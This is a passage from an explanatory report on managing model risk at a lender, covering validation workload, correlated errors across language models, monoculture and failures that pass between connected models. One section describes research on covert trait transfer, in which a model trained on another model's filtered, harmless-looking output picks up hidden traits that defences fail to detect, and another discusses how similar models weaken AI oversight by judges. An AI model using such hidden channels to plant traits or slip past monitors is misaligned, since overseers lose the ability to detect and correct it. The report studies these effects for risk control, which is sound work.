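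### A warning that managers dismissed

Another JPMorgan model, the comprehensive risk measure, showed the danger. It estimated, with 99% confidence, how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. Its estimate for the Chief Investment Office's credit portfolio was about $2.0 billion on 4 January and $3.2 billion on 18 January. Technical problems then stopped the calculation for five weeks. When it resumed, the estimate for 22 February was $6.3 billion.

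Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, received the figure on 2 March. He told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked "like garbage", and later told investigators he meant they were unreliable. On 7 March the head of the bank's model risk group, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, said the figure reflected $33 billion of growth in the portfolio and that the model hadn't changed. Martin-Artajo disputed both the growth and the method. Meanwhile, Hagan began looking for a way to divide the positions between two risk models to minimize the total capital requirement.

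Some doubt was reasonable. The bank had introduced the measure only the year before and was still adjusting it, and an estimate that doubles after a five-week breakdown deserves checking. The $6.3 billion estimate also came close to the $6.2 billion loss partly by luck, since the traders changed the portfolio a great deal after February. But Venkatakrishnan's explanation was easy to test by counting the positions. The Senate Subcommittee concluded that if the office had heeded the warning in early March, it could still have avoided the disastrous trades later that month.

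The lender could also use a second model as a safeguard, for example by running a general model on a sample of loan applications and comparing its default estimates with the formula's. This would help only if someone had to act on a large difference. Before the comparison starts, the lender should decide how large a difference requires an investigation, who will investigate, and what limits apply until the investigation is finished. The investigator should not report to the manager whose results would suffer if the higher estimate proved correct. The lender also has to include validators' time for this work in its staffing plan.

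### How much validation banks can manage

In 2026, banks of all sizes told ProSight that they had too few people, in-house and external, for model risk work. Most also wanted more non-validation support staff. They were comparing their teams with an ideal, so the answers don't prove that their validation was inadequate. Asked what prevented them from doing more validation, 69% of banks named cost and 55% named a lack of talent.

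Validators' workload is growing too. Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a study of 44 banks, found model risk teams taking on more AI work with flat resources, and the Risk.net article *From gatekeeper to coach* describes a model risk function dealing with resource cuts. Software can do some of the testing, but few of the banks accept a language model's assessment of another model without human approval.

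Banks ration their validators' time by model tier. In ProSight's survey, over 75% of institutions reviewed their top-tier models every year, and about three-quarters did a full independent validation of them at least every two years. A review is a lighter check than a full validation, and 68% said their reviews sometimes led to one. In RMA's 2024 survey, almost 90% of banks had found problems through such reviews, so they seem useful.

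Practice varies more for lower-risk models. Over half of ProSight's respondents reviewed every lower tier once a year, but about 30% said they did not validate their lowest-risk models. Some of these banks may validate such a model when it changes, since ProSight also describes them as not validating on a fixed schedule. SR 26-2 now lets a bank limit its work on an immaterial model to identifying it and monitoring for changes that would make it material.

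Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* reports banks' complaints that they use scarce staff to validate models of limited importance. Tiering gives the narrow plan an advantage, because validators can skip a minor model and still examine the major ones. But several low-tier models can together pose a large risk, so saving time on them carries some risk.

Banks can't rely on vendors for independent validation. Almost half of ProSight's respondents said that no more than 10% of their model vendors carried out independent validation and supplied evidence of it, and 85% said that no more than half of their vendors supplied validation reports. When a vendor's documentation was inadequate, 84% of institutions asked for more, and 10% accepted the vendor's assurance that the model was valid. Only 14% would stop using a vendor that failed to meet their requirements, and 96%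 had not ended any vendor relationship for this reason in three years.

If 10% of vendors provided an independent report, a lender that bought its 12 narrow models from 12 vendors would get about one. A lender that used one general model for all 12 uses would depend on a single vendor, so it would get either a report on that model or no report. A good report could shorten the lender's review of the general model but could not replace the tests of each use.

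### The lender's first year in person-weeks

The lender can now estimate how many validators each plan needs. A person-week is one week of one person's work. The person-week figures are invented, like the lender's other figures.

Suppose each narrow model takes an average of six weeks to validate. The 12 models then need 72 person-weeks. The general model needs 20 weeks of shared work, plus three weeks for each use:

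20 + (12 × 3) = 56 person-weeks

The general plan initially needs 16 fewer weeks of validation than the narrow models, but validators must recheck all 12 uses whenever the lender adopts a new version from the vendor. Suppose retesting takes 17 weeks per release, with five spent on the model itself and one on each use. With one release, the general plan needs 73 weeks in total, compared with 72 for the narrow models. With three releases, it needs 107.

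The narrow plan stays at 72 only if its models don't change when a vendor's model does. Fine-tuned models may not meet that condition, because if a vendor replaces their base model, developers have to fine-tune them again and validators have to retest them. Suppose that takes two weeks for each of the lender's five fine-tuned models, the ones that write text. If the lender had fine-tuned all 12 of its models from the vendor's base, every new release of that base would affect all of them.

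| Vendor releases adopted | General model | Narrow models, none affected | Narrow models, 5 affected | Narrow models, all 12 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 1 | 73 | 72 | 82 | 96 |
| 2 | 90 | 72 | 92 | 120 |
| 3 | 107 | 72 | 102 | 144 |

The result depends on how much retesting the lender is assumed to need after each release. Each release adds 17 weeks of work to the general plan and two weeks per vendor-dependent model to the narrow plan. The general plan takes less work before any releases. With eight or fewer dependent models, each release adds less work to the narrow plan, so after enough releases that plan takes less work overall. With nine or more, the general plan always takes less work. For the lender's actual mix of models, the general plan takes slightly less work with two releases and slightly more with three. Differences of two to five weeks are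 too small to matter when all the inputs are estimates.

If the lender holds a copy of the base model, it can avoid the retesting by leaving its five text models on the old version. It could do the same with a general model that runs on its own servers, which would then need only 56 weeks, less than any version of the narrow plan. If the lender uses a model on the vendor's servers, it can delay a new version only until the vendor withdraws the old one.

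Retraining adds validation work, just as a vendor release does. If the lender retrains each of its five text models three times after their first validation, and each revalidation takes two weeks, the total for the narrow models rises by 30 weeks to 102. However, the lender can choose when to retrain, and can wait if its validators are busy.

The totals cover validators' time only. Other people have to read the test outputs for the five text uses. If a judge model narrows these down to 700 per use, and each takes ten minutes, the reading comes to about 580 hours, or 15 weeks. Both plans need this reading in the first year. Under either plan, people would also have to read new outputs after any release that affects the text uses, because a new version writes different summaries. The seven numerical uses need much less work because past outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted, don't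 change, so the lender can test a new version on the same labelled cases.

Tiering also changes the totals. If the lender decides that three of its uses are too minor to validate, it saves 18 weeks with narrow models but only nine with the general model, because the 20 weeks of shared work remain. The first-year totals before any release would then be 54 weeks for the narrow models and 47 for the general model.

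If each validator can spend 44 weeks a year on this work, 72 person-weeks would take two people, 107 would take three and 144 would take four. The lender also needs the right mix of skills. Two people may not know enough about credit, property valuation, fraud, money laundering and language models to challenge the developers of 12 narrow models. Validating a general model requires deeper knowledge of one technology, but the validators still have to understand all 12 business processes to recognise a wrong answer.

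The timing of the work may matter more than its total. Validators can spread 12 narrow models across the year and start with the most important. A new version of the general model brings 17 weeks of work at once, which would take two people more than two months if they did nothing else. If the vendor withdraws the old version after one month, the lender must either suspend some of its uses or run them on the new version before anyone has finished testing it. Its validators would then be under much the same pressure as JPMorgan's reviewers. The lender could avoid this by getting the vendor to agree to keep each old version available for at least three months. It would have to ask for this term, since ProSight found that vendor contracts often contain no specific terms on model risk.

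## Adding up the risk of models that share something

A lender can validate each of its models and still not know how much risk they pose together. SR 26-2 attributes this aggregate risk partly to interactions between models and partly to assumptions, data or methods that several models share. A validator can look for errors that pass from one model to the next by testing the connected models together. But models that share data or a method can fail at the same time even if they aren't connected.

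For example, the lender's default and pricing models might both take applicants' incomes from the same data supplier. If the supplier starts sending monthly figures instead of annual ones, both models will go wrong at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

### Many small failures or a few large ones

Suppose each of the lender's 12 uses has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

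1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 21.5%

If 12 narrow models each have an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that all 12 fail is 0.02^12, which is practically zero. Suppose instead that one general model with the same 2% chance of failing does all 12 jobs, and any fault in it affects every use. The chance of at least one failure is only 2%, but the chance that all 12 uses fail is also 2%.

Narrow models with a common base fall between these extremes. If half of each model's risk comes from the base, there is a 1% chance that the base fails and all 12 models fail with it. Each model also has a 1% chance of failing by itself. The chance of at least one failure is

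1 − 0.99 × 0.99^12 ≈ 12.2%

and the chance that all 12 fail is about 1%. For n uses that each have a failure chance p, with a share s of that risk coming from the common cause, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − sp) × (1 − (1 − s)p)^n.

In the lender's narrow plan, only the five text models share a base. The seven numerical models might share a data feed instead. The table is based on the assumption that half of each narrow model's risk comes from whatever its group shares.

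| Arrangement | At least one use fails | Four or more fail | All 12 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 independent models | 21.5% | 0.007% | Almost never |
| 12 models with one base | 12.2% | 1% | 1% |
| Five with one base, seven independent | 18.3% | 1% | Almost never |
| Five with one base, seven with one data feed | 13.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| One general model, every fault shared | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The expected number of failures is about 0.24 a year in every row, or roughly one every four years. Independent models usually fail one at a time, whereas with the general model the lender would lose all 12 uses at once, on average every 50 years.

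Which pattern is worse depends on how many failures the lender can handle at once. If its staff could do only three of the 12 jobs by hand while someone repaired the models, the main danger would be four or more uses failing together. The arrangement in the fourth row would then be no safer than the general model, even though all 12 of its uses almost never fail together. If the lender could do all 12 jobs by hand for a week, it might prefer the general model, because it would have fewer failures to investigate and could repair all the uses with one correction.

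The last row is also too pessimistic about general models. Each use has its own instructions, permissions and data, and a mistake in one set of instructions affects only that use. If half of the general model's risk came from such mistakes, its figures would match those for 12 narrow models with one base. The comparison assumes that both kinds of model fail equally often, which a lender would have to check.

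### How often separate models make the same mistake

The shared half in these calculations is a guess, and most of the evidence for a better estimate comes from giving many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often than others, and accurate models agreed more often even when they came from different companies.

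A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two, so a lender that bought both might well believe they were independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so a high rate of agreement between them proves little. Their measure is

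(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Among 130 models, more accurate models were more similar, even though each model was compared only with models from other developers. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they seem to have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

More recent tests support this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with a known answer. Each model was right at least 91% of the time, yet the three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the models always err together. A standard formula converts an average correlation r among n models into the number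 of independent models that would provide as much information:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

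| Models | Task | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better response | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine, from seven families (Kohli) | Relating two sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three, from three companies (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. This distorts the results most for accurate models, which make few real errors. The correlation among Hossain and colleagues' strongest models barely changed after an adjustment for question difficulty, but that adjustment does not necessarily correct for wrong answer keys.

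A lender also can't work out how often all its models will fail together from the correlations between pairs of them. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. All three might be wrong together on a quarter of questions, or never, depending on how the third model's errors relate to the combined errors of the other two. Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.1%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above the prediction.

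### Whether several vendors help

A lender might try to reduce common-cause failures by building its five text models on base models from five vendors. This would probably reduce shared blind spots less than it seems. The strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as within one company (0.40). Chen found a somewhat larger gap on a mixture of tasks, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.46 between families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference on rough numerical estimates.

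*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that models from different vendors fail together probably because the vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common bases and test against the same benchmarks. The paper recommends measuring the models' independence instead of inferring it from vendors' names, and measuring again whenever a model changes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested a way to select varied groups of models. The selected groups gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, but the selected groups also left more questions unanswered on that benchmark and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

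Separate vendors do protect the lender from problems confined to one company, such as an outage, a stolen password or the sudden withdrawal of a version. The lender has to decide which kind of failure worries it more before it pays to validate five base models instead of one.

Very different models share fewer errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and a weak model can be independent simply because it makes many mistakes of its own. A majority vote of the six strongest models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

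These results matter most where the lender uses two models on the same case, such as when a general model gives a second opinion on default estimates or a judge model screens summaries for errors. The second model's agreement adds little reassurance if both tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

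Judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark other models' written answers. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%). The lender should therefore avoid a judge built on the same base model as its summariser.

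### Models that do different jobs

The lender's 12 models mostly do different jobs, so tests that give every model the same question may exaggerate how often they would fail together. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied models that do different jobs. They divided the share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if failures were independent. If two models each fail 10% of people, they should both fail the same 1% by chance. If they both fail the same 3%, the ratio is 3.

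One experiment used 1,000 German loan records to train two models. One predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and the other predicted whether its amount was above 2,000. The researchers trained the two models either on the same records or on separate ones. Models trained on the same records failed the same people more often, but their individual error rates were almost identical to those of models trained on separate records. A validator who checked only each model's accuracy would have seen almost no difference. The pattern appeared in most of the researchers' tests with other data, and it weakened as the training sets grew.

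This experiment is the closest match to the lender's seven numerical models, which are all trained on records of the lender's own customers. If the records misstate a customer's income, several of these models may give wrong results for that customer, even if they share no code.

The results for shared base models were less clear. On photographs, models adapted from a common base failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Training only a final layer and leaving the base unchanged produced more shared failures than fine-tuning the whole base, both on photographs and across four kinds of text. The lender's five fine-tuned text models may therefore be more independent than their common base suggests. But these experiments used much smaller and older models than a lender would use now, and the text tests compared failures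 by gender rather than by individual, because the texts had no individuals in common.

The lender could measure the overlap by running its numerical models on the same past customers and counting the customers that several models got wrong. This would take little extra work, because the validators already need labelled cases for most of these uses. If a shared fault accounted for a tenth of each model's risk rather than half, the chance of all 12 models failing together would be 0.2% instead of 1%.

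### Traits that pass through training data

Models can also acquire a shared fault from training examples that another model wrote, even when the examples look harmless, as Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After software removed everything except three-digit numbers and separators, they fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of these lists and asked for its favourite animal. It named cats more often than before.

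According to Jürß and Liò (2026) in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Cloud's team attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. When they do, a training step that helps the student imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it slightly towards the teacher's other traits. If this explanation is right, models that share a base are most at risk from training on each other's output.

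The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a common, low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all of the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student's answers named wolves 50% of the time when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but only 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training.

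Andrew Draganov and colleagues (2026) have since transferred traits between models with different bases, using ordinary written answers from which they had removed every explicit mention of the trait. Jürß and Liò report that none of the defences in that study reliably detected what remained. Their own test compares the average wording of the whole dataset, instead of single examples, with clean answers to the same questions. When they knew which model had written the data, the test found words related to the hidden topic in 97% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. It succeeded in 57% of cases when they didn't know. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports transfer in models that also handle images, where the student picked up the teacher's wording along with the trait.

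These experiments planted a trait deliberately, so they don't show how often a lender would pick one up by accident. But developers use large models to write training examples for small ones. If the lender used one general model to write the examples for all five of its text models, the five would have a common source of faults even if they were built on different base models. Staff who approved the examples one by one might see nothing wrong. The inventory's entry for data sources should therefore name any model that wrote the data.

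### People refused by every system

When many lenders use the same model, a common-cause failure can affect a whole market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of general models now support applications in finance, health care, education and other fields, so one fault can spread to all of them. It adds that seemingly independent models may also share weaknesses, and that faults are hard to fix after deployment because repairs disrupt everyone who depends on the model.

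Researchers call this dependence algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all grow the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In the paper's model, two firms rank the same candidates and take turns hiring one each. Each firm can use its own evaluators or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

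If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluators, their favourite would often be someone else, who would on average be better than anyone's second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always an algorithm, slightly better than the human evaluators, that both firms would rationally adopt even though together they would hire better people without it. An accurate enough algorithm still improves hiring overall. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

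Neither result is very informative about an individual whom the common algorithm misjudges. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, the chance that none of them would interview a given applicant would be 0.75^20, or 0.3%. When the firms used different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If they had all used one model to fill the same job, the figure would have been 75%, because every firm would have picked the same quarter.

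Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs. Others benefited in the simulation. When each firm had only one place, applicants who found a job under a single shared model tended to get one they preferred, because they received several offers and could choose. So monoculture concentrates both refusals and offers. In lending, where a bank can lend to one customer without turning away another, this benefit matters less and refusals are the main worry. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that systems already in use tended to fail the same people, and that improving individual models did little to change this.

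If the lender uses a default-prediction formula trained on its own borrowers, its decisions will probably differ from competitors' more often than if they all used the same licensed general model. An applicant it wrongly refuses then has a better chance of getting a loan elsewhere. This is a reason for society to prefer the narrow plan, but the lender gains little from it, and its validators cannot see whom other lenders refuse.

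### Immaterial models that add up

Faults that models share matter even when each model seems too small to validate. Suppose a larger bank has 40 narrow models that each affect $25 million of loans, and the bank treats anything below $30 million as immaterial. Under SR 26-2, it need do little more than list these models and watch for changes, even though together they affect $1 billion of loans.

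The total matters less if the models' errors are independent, because many of them cancel out. If each model misstates the value of its loans by a typical amount of $1 million (one standard deviation), the typical error in the total is $1 million times the square root of 40, or about $6.3 million. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

√(40 + 40 × 39 × 0.5) ≈ $28.6 million

If all 40 models use the same wrong forecast of house prices, the combined error could be $40 million. None of the 40 reviews would reveal this total, since each would show only a small error in a small model.

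The bank should therefore add up the exposure of all the models that share something. If 30 of them use one house-price forecast, that forecast affects $750 million and deserves a full review, even if the individual models do not. The bank also has to check that it isn't counting the same loans several times, since forty models that all work on one $25 million portfolio affect only $25 million.

A general model that did all 40 jobs would be much harder to overlook if it had its own inventory row, because that row would show $1 billion.

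### How banks add up model risk

Supervisors have not prescribed a method for adding up model risk. Guidehouse's *Can Aggregated Model Risk Be Larger Than the Sum*, a 2020 consultancy paper, describes two methods and a combination of them. In the first, a bank collects data on past losses caused by models and uses their frequency and size to project future losses. In the second, model owners fill in a scorecard that rates each model for complexity, impact and controls. The bank weights the ratings, partly by how closely a model is connected to others, and adds them up. The combined method starts from the losses and uses the scores where loss data is scarce.

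| Method | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past losses | Uses real events and gives a figure in dollars | Rare common-cause failures, and anything new |
| Scorecards | Easy to apply to every model | Faults that nobody thought to score; the size of a possible loss |
| Hybrid | A large gap between the two results shows that one needs correcting | Anything that both methods miss |

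Loss records are least useful for estimating the risk of rare failures in a shared base, which matter most here. If the base has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of seeing no failure in ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If the bank saw none, it would probably conclude that the risk was zero. Guidehouse also points out that a forecast of model losses is itself a model, with its own risks.

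Scorecards can include components that models share, but adding up the scores hides them. If the lender scored each of its 12 models at 5 out of 10, the total would be 60 whether the models shared a base or had nothing in common. The weight given to connections between models is also a matter of judgement, and weighting each model's score doesn't show which models would fail together.

To fill some of this gap, the lender could sort its inventory by base model, data source, vendor and main assumptions, then list what would stop working if each one failed. For base model B, the list might include five text uses, three of which staff could do by hand. This wouldn't give the probability of a failure, but it would show where the lender needs a fallback, and it would take hours, whereas collecting loss data takes years. The exercise depends on an accurate inventory, and vendors may not disclose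 what their own models are built on.

SR 26-2 calls adding up shared risk sound practice, but only for the seven numerical models in the narrow plan, where the lender may need it least. The OCC's framework for examiners implies no requirement to do it for AI. If a lender gave all 12 jobs to one general model, all 12 could fail from the same cause, yet no federal guidance would suggest that the lender add up the consequences.

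## Testing models that affect one another

Two models that share no data, base model or vendor can still fail together if one relies on the other's output. The lender's validators could approve its property valuation model and its default formula on good evidence without testing them together. An interaction effect is a failure caused by how models are connected, even though each model passed its own tests.

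### Four ways that sound models fail together

Errors can pass down a chain. Behind a refused mortgage there may be five steps: the lender values the property, estimates the chance of default, sets a price, checks whether repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's income, and drafts a letter. Suppose each step is right for 95% of these applications. If errors are independent and nobody catches any, the whole chain is right for

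0.95^5 ≈ 77%

of them. The figure would be 95% if all five steps failed on the same applications, and 75% if no two ever did. Correlated errors make a second opinion less useful, but in a chain they spoil fewer cases.

Separate tests can miss these errors. A validator may test the default formula on past loans using the prices at which the properties sold, but in use the formula receives estimates. If a $300,000 house secures a $240,000 loan, the loan is 80% of the house's value. A valuation that is 10% too high lowers that figure to 73%, so the default formula will calculate too low a risk even if the formula itself is correct.

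Improving a model can also cause harm if a threshold was set using the old version. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default exceeds 8%, which excludes 10,000 of its 100,000 applicants. It then replaces the default formula with a more accurate one whose estimates are all a quarter higher. The cutoff would have to rise to 10% to exclude the same people, but nobody changes it, and the lender refuses 14,000. Although the new formula passed validation, the lender now refuses 4,000 more people at a level of risk it used to accept. With a licensed general model, a vendor's update could shift the estimates in the same way, on a date the lender didn't choose.

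Models also affect the data used to train other models. The lender's staff call the overdue customers whom the ranking model puts at the top of its list. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 identical accounts, and a call raises the chance of recovering the money from 20% to 40%. If the model ranks one group slightly higher and staff call only that group, the recorded recovery rates will be 40% and 20%. A ranking model retrained on these records would rate the first group as twice as likely to pay. The loss forecast, trained on the same records, would predict losses of 60% in the first group and 80% in the second. Calling a random sample of low-ranked customers would expose the mistake. A general model that never trains on the lender's records avoids this loop, but a validator who tested it on those records would still be misled.

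Finally, two models can have conflicting effects on the same customer. Suppose staff persuade an overdue customer to clear the debt in a single payment. The money-laundering model flags the payment because it is far larger than usual, and the lender holds it for review. The account therefore stays overdue, the ranking model keeps it on the list, and staff keep calling. If 500 customers a year pay this way and the money-laundering model flags 10% of the payments, the lender chases 50 people for money they have already sent.

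Accidents of this type can happen even when every component works as designed, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems. Using one general model for both jobs wouldn't prevent them. The model would handle the overdue account and the payment as separate requests, so it would have no information about the telephone call when it scored the payment unless someone supplied it.

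### Mapping the links

Twelve models form 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs. Testing every pair would be wasteful because most are unrelated. The inventory's field for upstream and downstream models should show which pairs are linked. Suppose the lender finds eight direct links.

| Model | Models that use its output | Models it reaches through those | Total reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property valuation | Default, loss forecast | Price, overdue ranking, refusal letters | 5 |
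| Default formula | Price, loss forecast, overdue ranking | Refusal letters | 4 |
| Call notes | Complaints summariser | Refusal letters | 2 |
| Price | Refusal letters | None | 1 |
| Complaints summariser | Refusal letters | None | 1 |

The default formula has the most direct links, but the valuation model affects more models in total, so a validator who counted only direct links would rank them in the wrong order. Tracing the map backwards from the refusal letters shows that five models affect them, so the letters are a good place to look for errors that began elsewhere.

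US supervisors have asked banks to do this kind of analysis. Risk.net's *Model risk managers grapple with interconnectedness* reports that some banks responded with network theory, the mathematics of points and the links between them. Some also tried machine learning, but Central Banking's *Regulators wary of machine learning in bank models* describes supervisors' concerns about this use. Banks acknowledged that they couldn't "hide behind a complex tool".

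The fullest public account is *How to reduce a domino effect* (Litvinova and Dighe, 2018), by two employees of the US bank State Street. It describes a network of models connected by arrows that show which way information flows. Litvinova and Dighe gave each model a risk score from its own validation, then traced every path by which it could affect others. A model that seems low-risk in isolation can rank highly once these paths are counted, and its owner may not know how much depends on it.

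Litvinova and Dighe applied the method to the models State Street used for the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, which asks whether a bank could survive a severe recession. The most important upstream model generated the economic scenarios, which most of the other models used. An important downstream model was the tool that combined their results. Litvinova and Dighe report that these findings matched their intuition, which is reassuring about the method but also suggests that an experienced employee could have named both models without it. Stress-test models have few links to models outside the group, so they are easier to map than all of a bank's models. Litvinova and Dighe give no example of the map revealing a fault or preventing a loss.

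With only eight links, the lender can draw its map by hand. Links that don't pass through software are harder to find. The overdue ranking affects the loss forecast through recovery records and the money-laundering model through what customers do after a telephone call. Neither link appears in the table. To find them, staff would have to ask which models' decisions shaped each set of training data and which models act on the same customers.

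### Knight Capital and the software between models

The US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012 because of a fault in software that linked other parts of its trading system. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, described what happened in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used an automated router to divide large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

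In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new trading programme on the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old activation flag. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but that information never reached the router.

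The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't generally review messages of this type. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. An earlier review of Knight's controls had mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

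Knight's router followed fixed rules and didn't estimate anything, so it would fall outside SR 26-2's definition of a model, and a map of only models would have left it out. The lender's rule on repayments is also outside the definition, even though it sits between the price and the refusal letter, and so is the software that carries a property value to the default formula. The lender should put both on its map under either plan, because a general model also needs software to supply its inputs and act on its answers.

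### Testing the connections

An end-to-end test runs past applications through the whole chain and compares the final result with the right one. It needs fewer labelled cases than the 3,000 for a single use, because a success rate of about 77% needn't be measured to within half a percentage point, and by the same formula about 1,700 cases would measure it to within two points. To establish the right final result, the validator may have to read the letter as well as check the decision. The validator should also keep every intermediate output. If a letter is wrong, the validator can then replace the estimated property value with the true one and rerun the later steps to see whether the valuation caused the error.

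The validator can also plant an error and track how far it spreads. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested groups of AI agents by putting a false statement in the first agent's instructions. In systems arranged as a chain, the error spread from one agent to the next. The lender could add a zero to 100 property values and count how many of these errors reach a decision unnoticed. If a check after each step caught 60% of that step's errors, and staff corrected them, each step would be right 98% of the time and the whole chain about 90%, up from 77%.

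When one model changes, the validator should replay old cases through the chain with the old version and then the new one. This needs no labelled answers, because the validator is only looking for decisions that change. In the earlier example, a replay would show refusals rising from 10% to 14% before the lender turned anyone away. Someone would then have to decide whether the new refusals are correct or the threshold needs to move. Replays can't detect feedback, because past customers can't react to decisions the new version would have made.

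A replay is easiest to interpret when only one model has changed. A new version of a general model changes every step that uses it, and the effects may partly cancel out in the cases the validator chooses. The lender could switch one use at a time if the vendor keeps the old version available, but each combination of old and new versions would need its own replay.

The last test is to run the chain with one model removed. If the valuation model stops working, the software might send the default formula a blank, a zero or yesterday's value for another house. A zero might lead the lender to refuse every applicant, while an average value could hide the problem for weeks. Removal also shows how much a model contributes. If decisions are just as good when the purchase price replaces the estimated value, the lender can retire the valuation model and two of its eight links. Knight's attempted repair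 shows why it is best to practise removals before an emergency.

The estimate of 72 person-weeks for validating the narrow models did not include this work. If each of the eight direct links takes half a week to test, the narrow plan needs another four weeks. The general plan also needs another four weeks if the lender keeps the same links between its uses.

### What studies of AI agents add

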